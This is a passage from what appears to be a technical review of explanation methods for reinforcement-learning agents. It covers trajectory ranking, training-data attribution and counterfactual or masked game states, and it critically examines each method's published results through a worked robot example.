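Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole runs instead of single moments. They multiply each state's Q-value gap by a measure of how close the state is to the goal, then average over the run:

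importance of a run = average of [max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)] × |V(s) / V(goal)|

V(s) is the expected return from state s. They also tried four other multipliers, such as how decisively the policy favours one action, but this one worked best.

They tested it on runs recorded throughout training, which included both good and bad play. The two games were Lunar Lander and Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height as quickly as possible. The table gives averages for the five highest-ranked runs.

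| Game | Ranked by | Reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Q-value gap alone | −69.0 | 70.0 |
| Acrobot | Gap and closeness to goal | −67.8 | 68.8 |
| Lunar Lander | Q-value gap alone | 116.9 | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | Gap and closeness to goal | 207.1 | 319.2 |

The difference is tiny in Acrobot and large in Lunar Lander, where selecting by the gap alone had produced runs in which the lander was still going at the 1,000-step time limit.

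Clifford and colleagues then took the best run from each ranking, forced a different action at each step, and let the agent continue. For the runs chosen with the new formula, every deviation took longer in Acrobot or earned less in Lunar Lander. For the runs chosen by the gap alone, some deviations did better than the original run. They conclude that the classic measure had failed to find an optimal run and so gave a confusing or incorrect explanation.

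This treats the best run as the most explanatory one, which is doubtful. Anyone who only wants a good run can sort the recordings by reward, without any Q-values. A run that a single change would have improved may be more useful because it exposes a mistake, and Amir and Amir wanted their summaries to include failures as well as successes. Showing that every deviation does worse confirms that the agent acted well, but it doesn't explain why the alternatives were worse, and neither does the Q-value contrast.

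The deviations may also have done better simply because the agent had improved since the early runs. If the agent follows its final policy after the forced action, a deviation from an early run continues under a better policy than the original run did.

The averaging also favours short runs. In the robot's first building, the junction is the only state with a choice, so it supplies the only term above zero, 1.881 × 6.561 / 10 = 1.234. (The goal here is the last state before the prize, worth 10.) The lower route takes five steps, so its average score is 0.25. A safe climb takes three steps and scores 0.41. A climb that ends in a fall on the second step scores highest, at 0.62. The published procedure picks the run with the best outcome from the top few, which could hide this problem but doesn't remove it.

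Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers less insight into a fully trained agent because its runs are nearly all alike. They suggest instead looking for the few critical states within one run, which is close to what HIGHLIGHTS already did.

### Two falls in ten climbs

The fall that is missing from the robot's present behaviour may still be in its training records. Suppose the robot learned from 20 recorded runs, ten in each corridor, and its Q-values are the average discounted returns. Every run in the lower corridor returned 6.561. Eight climbs returned 8.1 and two ended in a fall, for a return of −9:

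Q(up) = (8 × 8.1 − 2 × 9) / 10 = 4.68

We can now delete some of the runs and calculate the averages again.

| Runs deleted | Q(down) | Q(up) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.561 | 4.68 | Down |
| One fall | 6.561 | 6.2 | Down |
| Both falls | 6.561 | 8.1 | Up |
| All eight safe climbs | 6.561 | −9 | Down |
| All ten lower runs | 0 | 4.68 | Up |

Deleting both falls changes the contrast from 1.881 to −1.539, which reverses the choice. A visitor learns that the robot avoids the stairs because it fell twice in ten climbs, and might reasonably ask for more climbs before trusting the estimate.

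Deleting either fall alone doesn't change the choice, so a program that tested one run at a time would wrongly mark both as irrelevant. Deleting the lower runs also reverses the choice, but only because Q(down) then stays at its starting value of zero. The visitor learns very little from this about why the robot prefers the lower route.

The records can also distinguish cases that have the same Q-values. When the toll of 2 replaces the penalty for falling, the safe climbs return 6.3 and the falls return −1.8, which again average 4.68. But deleting the falls raises Q(up) only to 6.3, and the robot still goes down.

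### Retraining without each group of runs

Even 20 runs have more than a million possible subsets, and a neural network would need retraining for each one. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, therefore remove runs in groups. Their method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs and never acts during training. It has five steps:

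1. A neural network that processes sequences turns each run, or piece of a run, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It produces an output for every observation, action and reward, and the embedding is their average.
2. A clustering program, X-means, groups runs with similar embeddings and chooses the number of groups itself.
3. The embeddings are summed and rescaled to give one embedding for the whole dataset, and another for the dataset without each cluster.
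4. A new agent trains on each reduced dataset, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights as the original.
5. In the state to be explained, the program finds the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several tie, it picks the one whose dataset changed least, and attributes the decision to the cluster missing from that dataset.

The last step is to search for the smallest change to the data that would alter the decision. The program then shows the user the three runs from that cluster that best match the situation.

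Deshmukh and colleagues applied this method to a grid world with lava, the submarine game Seaquest, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They grouped 60 grid-world runs into ten clusters, 717 Seaquest runs into eight, and 1,000 HalfCheetah runs into ten. Some clusters had a recognisable theme, such as falling into the lava, refilling the submarine's oxygen or taking long strides. In one grid cell, the method attributed the agent's move to the right to three runs, only one of which passed through that cell. Runs that never visit a cell can still influence the agent's choice there, because a value learned in one place spreads to the states that lead there.

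The grid results look reasonable. Removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of cases, and the program attributed every decision to one of three clusters. In Seaquest, however, the action changed in about 90% to 94% of cases whichever cluster was removed. If all different actions count as equally far from the original, almost every cluster ties for almost every decision, and the size of the change to the dataset breaks the tie. This fits the published figures, in which the two clusters whose removal changed the dataset least received 57% of the attributions and the two whose removal changed it most received 9%.

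Retraining alone may have produced a different agent each time. Deshmukh and colleagues could have checked this by removing random runs instead of a cluster and counting how often the action changed. Without that comparison, the Seaquest attributions are weak evidence about what the agent learned from.

Deshmukh and colleagues also ran a study with ten people who knew the grid well. In 70% of cases, the run that participants said best explained an action was one the method had attributed it to. When they could choose several runs, nine of the ten picked one of the attributed runs, but they picked another no more often than a random run. Deshmukh and colleagues count the agreement as support for their method and the disagreement as people failing to identify the real influences, so no result could have counted against the method.

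### Four claims, tested again

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce this work and tested four claims. The original code covered only the grid world, so they had to rebuild the other environments.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Training on fewer runs lowers the value of the starting state | Partly held |
| Runs in the same cluster share a high-level pattern | Partly held |
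| Distant runs influence the agent's decisions | Partly held |
| People correctly identify the attributed runs | Not supported |

The original results already gave reason to doubt the first claim. Two of the eight retrained Seaquest agents had higher starting values than the original agent (87.3 and 89.2, against 86.0), which undermines the idea that each cluster held behaviour the agent needed. The attributions could still be correct, because removing data can change a decision without making the agent worse.

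For the second claim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried other clustering algorithms and encoders. For the third, they added a numerical measure because the original evidence was mostly selected examples. They could not support the fourth claim because the original experiment was so limited.

Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more favourable in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They also rebuilt Seaquest and HalfCheetah, and concluded that the method was effective. But participants in their study found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments, where an explanation would be most useful.

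The explanation depends heavily on how the program clusters the robot's 20 runs. Suppose it splits the ten climbs into two groups of five, each with one fall. Deleting either group leaves four safe climbs and one fall, which still average 4.68, so the choice doesn't change. Deleting the lower runs does change it, so the program would attribute the robot's decision to those runs. The explanation would omit the falls, although deleting just those two runs reverses the choice.

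### Agents with several objectives

Some agents have more than one objective and a user who sets the balance between them. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, adapt the method to measure how particular kinds of behaviour affect that balance. They record a trained agent under three different preferences, cut the runs into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, and cluster the pieces. They then train one new agent on all the pieces and others with one cluster missing. Finally, they compare how much each new agent earns for each objective:

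change for an objective = (return with all clusters − return without the cluster) / return with all clusters

In HalfCheetah, the objectives were speed and saving energy. The table gives the returns when the user weights them equally.

| Agent | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Original trained agent | 1,975 | 2,417 where energy counted most |
| New agent, all clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
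| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The original agent's energy figure comes from the setting in which energy counted for three quarters of the total. Cluster 0 consisted of small, slow hops, and without it the new agent ran faster and used more energy. Cluster 2 had long strides, and removing it had the opposite effect. The TREX paper's discussion describes cluster 0 backwards, but its results table and the pictures of the robot agree.

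The recordings come from the finished agent, so TREX shows what a copy learns from that agent's behaviour, not what the agent itself learned from. The copies do not always match the original closely. In one setting of a swimming task, the original agent scored 51 for speed and the copy trained on every cluster scored 70. That gap of about 18 points is nearly as large as the largest effect of removing a single cluster, about 19 points. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge both this mismatch and the burden of training another agent for every cluster.

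### Replaying the training log

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) saves every update made by a Q-learning agent that stores its Q-values in a table. It then replays the updates in their original order with chosen ones left out, which avoids retraining the agent in the usual sense. Replaying all the updates reproduces the Q-values exactly, so any difference comes from the missing updates.

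In one study, an agent drove a simulated car around a 232-metre loop, and the researchers labelled updates that involved events such as collisions, leaving the road or touching the edge of a lane. With the full log, the agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It reached the goal from none when the replay left out the labelled updates from the final stage of training. Those made up 22% of that stage's updates, so the agent's failure without them is not very surprising.

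The explanations of single decisions are more informative. In one state, the car braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. The program traced this choice to training episode 435, in which the car had accelerated straight ahead in the same state and gone off the road.

| Replay | Q-value contrast, car | Q-value contrast, robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 6.14 | 1.881 |
| Bad event kept, penalty removed | 0.48 | 0.081 |
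| Bad event deleted | −1.49 | −1.539 |

The robot's figures come from its 20 runs and follow the same pattern. Deleting the bad events reverses both choices, but removing only the penalties doesn't. A fall also makes the robot lose the prize, just as leaving the road ends the car's trip.

Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions that came shortly before one of the altered agents failed. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad events, or only their penalties, made the original agent choose the same action as the agent that failed. Removing a single event was enough in 25. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen bad events from elsewhere never changed the decision. The Seaquest experiment lacked this kind of check. However, deleting ordinary experiences of the foil changed 6 of the 26 decisions where the researchers could try it, so the bad events were not always the only cause.

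Exact replay can still mislead. In CliffWalking, a small grid with a cliff beside the start, the value of stepping off the cliff was originally −109. Deleting every fall left that value at zero, and the agent then walked off the cliff repeatedly until time ran out. As with the robot's deleted lower runs, the starting value had taken the place of the missing experience.

### What the records add to the contrast

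The two kinds of trace answer different parts of the visitor's four questions.

| Question | Q-value contrast | Clips of behaviour | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action ranks higher? | Settles it for a greedy agent | Show the action taken | Show which data the ranking depends on |
| What outcomes make up the value? | Adds them into one number | Show some that follow the chosen action | Show recorded outcomes of both actions, if the agent tried both |
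| What experience produced the estimate? | No answer | No answer | Can identify it, if the records are complete |
| What in the present state does it depend on? | No answer | Viewers may guess by comparing clips | No direct answer |

Decomposing a Q-value doesn't show which past experiences produced it. Reward bars and belief maps show what the agent expects, and influence predictors learn from training experience but keep only a running estimate of it. Training records can show that the robot expects to fall because of two particular climbs, but not whether it would climb stairs with a handrail, unless it has encountered one before.

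### Agents that collect their own data

Most reinforcement-learning agents act while they learn, so each experience affects what they do next and therefore what they experience later. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, argue that this makes retraining too costly and breaks methods designed for fixed datasets. They limit the question to one round of training, in which the agent collects a batch of experience and then learns from it. For each record in the batch, they calculate

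influence = sum over updates of (gradient of log π(a|s)) · (gradient of the training objective for that record)

A gradient is the direction in which changing the network's weights raises a quantity fastest. A record's influence is positive if learning from it also makes action a more likely in state s. Computing this influence requires no retraining, and the method works on actor-critic agents, whose choices a Q-value contrast may not explain.

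Researchers used influence scores, each covering one round of training, to follow how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records showed the car slowing down with a good result, or doing something else with a bad one, in almost any situation. Later, they came mainly from situations in which the car was close behind another. Near the end, most influences were close to zero. The experience that produced a habit may therefore come from a much earlier batch, and a score for the latest round can't trace the habit back to it.

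*RL-IF* (2026) tries to estimate these longer effects, including how one piece of experience changes the data the agent collects afterwards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes two counterfactual questions that have the same answer for a fixed dataset but not for a learner that shapes its own data. D'BEAST keeps the rest of the log fixed, and Irfan and colleagues say it doesn't model how the agent would have explored differently.

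The difference matters even for the robot. With the two falls deleted and the other 18 runs kept, it goes up the stairs. But the stairs still have a 20% risk of a fall, and if the robot keeps learning, a fall on any of its next three climbs would bring Q(up) below 6.561 again and send it back to the lower corridor.

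## Changing the situation until the agent acts differently: counterfactual game states

Training records can show that two falls taught the robot to avoid the stairs, but not what would have to be different now for it to go up. A counterfactual state shows that difference. It is a version of the present state in which the agent would choose the foil, and it should differ from the original as little as possible. The highway videos instead kept the state and changed the action.

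Huber, Demmler and colleagues give an example from Pacman in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023). The agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner, either because it is avoiding a ghost or because it hasn't recognised the path. If the agent takes that path once the ghost is erased from the picture, the ghost was probably the reason.

### Where the robot's choice flips

In the robot's first building, let p be the risk of falling on the stairs. Going down is worth 6.561 whatever the risk, and

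Q(up) = 8.1(1 − p) − 9p = 8.1 − 17.1p

The two routes have equal value when 8.1 − 17.1p = 6.561, which gives p = 0.09. If the robot can see how risky the stairs are and has learned the correct value for each level of risk, its choice changes as follows.

| Risk of falling | Q(up) | Q(down) − Q(up) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.68 | +1.881 | Down |
| 15% | 5.535 | +1.026 | Down |
| 10% | 6.39 | +0.171 | Down |
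| 9% | 6.561 | 0 | Tie |
| 5% | 7.245 | −0.684 | Up |

A counterfactual state with a risk of 8.9% shows the visitor that the risk matters and roughly how much safer the stairs would have to be for the robot to go up. It doesn't show the prizes, the penalty for a fall, or that the robot would prefer going up by only 0.017 at that risk. The Q-value contrast of 1.881 measures the size of the preference but doesn't show which features of the building it depends on.

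We can relate the two answers if we know how fast the contrast changes. Each percentage point of risk changes it by 0.171, so a contrast of 1.881 means the robot is 11 percentage points from the boundary.

Counterfactual states can also distinguish cases that have identical Q-values. With the toll of 2 in place of the penalty for falling, going up is worth only 6.3 even if nobody ever falls, so no handrail would change the robot's choice. A visitor who tries adding a handrail learns that the penalty for falling was not the reason for the choice.

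Deciding which change is the smallest is harder. The robot would also go up if the upper prize rose from 10 to just over 12.9, or if the lower prize fell below about 7.13. Percentage points of risk and units of reward have no common scale. Methods that work on images usually count changed pixels or measure distances inside a neural network, and neither measure reflects how hard a change would be to make in the world.

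### Redrawing Space Invaders

When an agent plays a game from screen images, the program explaining its choices has to draw the altered situation. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) uses several neural networks to do this for Atari games.

1. An encoder compresses the game image into 16 numbers. Another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and training penalises the encoder when it succeeds. The encoder therefore learns to leave out whatever affects the agent's choice.
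2. A generator learns to redraw the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities, because the encoder has removed that information.
3. To explain a choice, the program changes the agent's internal summary of the image until the foil becomes more likely. It gives the resulting probabilities to the generator, which draws a new image.

If z₀ is the original summary, in a compressed form that a further network has learned, the third step looks for a new summary z that minimises

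‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − probability of the foil given z)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the foil becomes more likely. The search uses no Q-values, so it works on actor-critic agents such as the ones in this study.

Some of the images are easy to interpret. One from Seaquest shows that the agent would turn round and fire if an enemy appeared on its left. Another Seaquest image contains two submarines, although no training image did.

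Thirty people who had just played Space Invaders for five minutes rated, from 1 to 6, how real images looked. Real images averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a simplified version of the method 1.93. Olson and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of real and generated images, but a gap of almost a full point suggests people could see some difference.

In the second study, Olson and colleagues asked 60 people to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. One agent had trained normally and the other with its own ship hidden from it, but the two scored about the same. Participants watched a video of each agent, said which was flawed, and chose which of four kinds of object it couldn't see. They then studied ten explanations for each agent, noting which objects it seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a tally of their notes and answered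 the same questions again.

Half the participants saw generated images. The other half saw real ones, which the program had picked from 25 million recorded steps as the closest match in which the agent acted differently.

| Explanation | Found the flawed agent, before | After | Named the exact flaw, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Closest real images | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

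The real images often showed a very different moment, sometimes the start of a new game, and participants said they were confusing. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the comparison makes it unlikely that practice alone produced the other group's improvement.

The task suited the generated images particularly well. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's altered images, so participants only had to notice the object that stayed still. Olson and colleagues had also used a stronger training setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its images easier to see, which may have helped.

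### Translating one action into another

Huber and colleagues thought the training of Olson's generator did too little to make it produce images that change the agent's action. Their own method, GANterfactual-RL, groups recorded images by the action the agent takes. It then treats the task as converting an image from one group to another, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. The generator must change what distinguishes the two groups and keep everything else the same.

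The generator learns by minimising a total of three losses:

adversarial loss + λ₁ × classification loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss

- The adversarial loss is high when a second network can tell the generated image from a real one.
- The classification loss is high when that network does not assign the image to the foil's group.
- The reconstruction loss is high when translating the image back to the original action fails to restore it.

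The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two count. The classification loss uses a separate network that has learned to predict the agent's action, so an image can lower this loss without changing what the agent does.

Huber and colleagues therefore fed the finished images to the agents and measured how often each agent took the requested action, a share they call validity. They tested three Pacman agents with different rewards and the two Space Invaders agents from Olson and colleagues.

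| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, rewarded most for eating blue ghosts | 28% | 59% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 17% | 53% |

The agents had five or six actions, so an image unrelated to the request would succeed roughly one time in five or six. Olson and colleagues' method did little better than chance. Its images had still helped people find the flawed agent, which suggests that an explanation can be useful for one task without correctly showing when the agent would act differently.

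Even the newer method failed about half the time on Pacman. Its validity for the first Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45% when duplicates were left in the training data and the number of images for each action wasn't balanced.

### Understanding an agent and choosing one

Huber and colleagues then tested whether the images helped people understand the three Pacman agents. Participants saw five important moments for each agent, with a slider under each picture that turned the original image into the altered one. They then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and scored one point for each agent they got right.

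| Explanation | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' images | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL images | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.001) and the group with Olson and colleagues' images (p = 0.038). These results call for caution because the researchers excluded people who never looked at the altered images. This removed 7 of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group but nobody from the group without explanations, which had no altered images to look at. The people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more attentive than average.

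Participants also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf if the goal was to score more points or to survive longer. The explanations made no significant difference on this task. Choosing well also requires knowledge of the game, because an agent that takes risks to eat blue ghosts can outscore one that lives longer.

Participants who saw Olson and colleagues' images were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none, and the GANterfactual-RL group was no more satisfied. Some complained of visual artefacts.

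In both studies, a program chose the foil instead of a person. Olson and colleagues' program picked the action that needed the largest change in its internal summary, and Huber and colleagues' picked a change of direction. The results therefore show that altered images can reveal an agent's general habits, but not that people can use them to answer their own questions about a particular move.

### Similar pictures, distant states

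Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) object in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that these methods treat an agent's choice like a single prediction. In a sequential task, two states that look almost the same can be many moves apart or have no path between them. For example, a game state with the goal moved by one square looks much like the original, but the player can't reach it because no move shifts the goal.

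This matters most when the user wants advice. Counterfactual explanations became popular for decisions such as loans, where a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. Advice is of little use if it takes years to follow or no longer works by the time the applicant has followed it.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent chooses the foil. They score each sequence on three measures, where lower is better:

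- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself. If an agent prefers the blue key to the red one, an explanation that starts with it picking up the red key says little about how it behaves.
- Stochastic uncertainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the foil after the sequence, given that chance may change the situation on the way.

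The program builds a tree of possible futures, adds up the weighted scores, and discards any state where the agent doesn't choose the foil. It then returns the best remaining state.

The fidelity score turns Q-values into probabilities with the same exponential rule as the Boltzmann policy, so doubling every reward changes the score even though a greedy agent behaves exactly as before. The scale the designer chose for the rewards can therefore affect which explanation the user sees.

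Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a small grid world. The agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, while trees and walls that block the way can grow back.

| Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a state | 100% | 75.4% |
| State obeys the game's rules | 76% | 100% |
| Agent chooses the foil there | 58% | 100% |

RACCER's two perfect scores follow from its design, because it changes the state only by the game's rules and discards any state that fails the last test. It found no state in 123 cases, but in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never have chosen the foil. GANterfactual-RL was also at a disadvantage because its designers built it for images.

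In a user study, people saw altered states for two agents and then predicted what each would do in new situations. The 63 people shown RACCER's explanations were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the 58 people shown GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185). The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it how much either method helped. When participants were asked which agent was cheaper or faster, both groups scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

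### A handrail is not reachable

Reachability is a sensible requirement for advice but can rule out the best explanation. The robot at the junction would go up if the risk of falling were lower, and its owner could lower that risk by fitting a handrail. But the robot can't fit one, and nothing else it can do leads to a state where it would go up. RACCER considers only the actions available in the environment, so it would find no answer. Gajcin and Dusparic's 2022 review also includes outside events, such as a road that is no longer blocked, among the things an explanation might change.

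Two people who ask the same question may need different counterfactual states as answers. A visitor who wants to know why a robot avoids the stairs needs a state that isolates the reason, whether or not the robot could reach it, but someone who has to act within the rules of a game needs a state they can reach.

The choice of method also affects how long people wait for an explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER on an agent that moves bicycles between five docking stations. After many hours of training, GANterfactual-RL produced a state in under a millisecond, but only 82% of its states were plausible. The others broke rules such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold. All of RACCER's states were plausible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds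 to produce.

One of these versions, RACCER-Rewind, changes the agent's recent past instead of its future, so its explanations come closer to showing what should have been different. But any change of action counted in the experiment, so the explanations had no particular foil. Gajcin and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on users.

### Which pixels support the action

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, which marks the parts of the image that support the chosen action without changing the situation. The strategy-game study used saliency maps for a similar purpose. The method trains a network to produce one mask for each action. A mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The program keeps pixels with values near 1, replaces those near 0 with plain background, and shows the result to the agent.

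The training objective is

L = L_action + λ₁ L_rest + λ₂ L_area

L_action has two parts. If z(i,j) is the agent's score for action j when it sees the image masked for action i, and a is the action the agent chose, they are

−log [ exp z(a,a) / Σⱼ exp z(a,j) ]

−log [ exp z(a,a) / Σᵢ exp z(i,a) ]

The first part pushes the agent to prefer the chosen action to the others when that action's mask is applied. The second part makes the chosen action score higher with its own mask than with any other action's mask. This makes the network less likely to mark features that support every action equally, as beak and feathers did for the crow and the magpie.

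L_rest is low when the pixels outside the mask leave the agent undecided among all its actions. L_area keeps the masks close to a set size, because a mask covering the whole image would otherwise score well.

The IJCAI conference version, *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), compares VisionMask with five other methods. LIME, RISE, SARFA and a method by Greydanus and colleagues alter parts of the image and measure the effect. Explainer, the closest rival, also learns its masks but doesn't contrast the actions with one another. The table shows how often the agent took its original action when it saw only the marked parts.

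| Game | VisionMask | Explainer | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9% | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Enduro (car racing) | 98.7% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| Ms. Pacman | 98.7% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| VizDoom | 87.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Highway driving | 98.1% | 95.0% | 97.6% |

VisionMask did best in every game, though sometimes by a small margin. The measure favours it because, unlike the four older methods, it is trained to produce masks that keep the agent's action the same.

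Two other tests add or remove pixels in order of importance and track the probability of the chosen action. VisionMask scored best on both tests in every game except Mario, where RISE did slightly better at removal. The scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. In Mario, VisionMask's score for adding pixels was 67.5 with plain background and 51.7 with black.

A mask shows what supports an action but not what would change it, so Zuo and colleagues also erased objects the mask had marked. When they removed a carnivorous plant, Mario jumped right instead of moving left. When they removed a shark in Seaquest, the submarine stopped firing. Another Mario example is more convincing because it includes a comparison. Erasing a brick wall changed the action, but erasing the ground behind Mario didn't.

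The evidence from people for VisionMask is much weaker. In the user study, 63 participants saw nine masked decisions and were asked whether the masks were reasonable and matched their own understanding. More than 89% of the responses were positive, but the study didn't compare VisionMask with another method or ask participants to predict anything. It therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that VisionMask significantly improves human understanding.

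### Images the agent has never met

The basic test of faithfulness is to show the agent the altered state and see whether it chooses the foil. Validity and VisionMask's accuracy both depend on the agent's own response, so neither requires a second model to imitate the agent.

However, Olson and colleagues warn that a high probability for the foil can be misleading, because an agent may assign it even when the image is obviously fake or the changes are too small to see. GANterfactual-RL altered between 27% and 55% of the pixel values in Pacman images, although the average change was at most 0.5% of the possible range. A viewer who sees that a ghost has moved can't be sure whether that move or faint changes elsewhere made the agent act differently. Undoing the visible changes one at a time would help to settle this.

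Some images show situations that never occur in the game. Saulières reproduces one, made with Olson and colleagues' method, in which Ms. Pacman is missing. An agent will still choose an action for such an image, but nothing in its training taught it to respond sensibly. The choice may reveal more about how its network handles strange inputs than about why it acted as it did in the original game.

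The test itself can create an unfamiliar state. The Atari agents take the last four frames as input so that they can detect movement, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one. Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times, so everything appeared to stand still. A ghost that had been approaching would appear motionless, which might change the agent's action even if the generated frame were otherwise perfect.

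The robot's handrail raises the same difficulty. Suppose the robot chooses its actions from camera images and has never seen a handrail. If the owner adds one to the picture and the robot goes up, it may have treated the stairs as safer, or it may have failed to recognise them as stairs. Adding a handrail-shaped object that gives no support would be a useful comparison. But if the robot has never learned that handrails prevent falls, a real one may not change what it does, and the visitor could wrongly conclude that the risk of falling didn't affect its choice.
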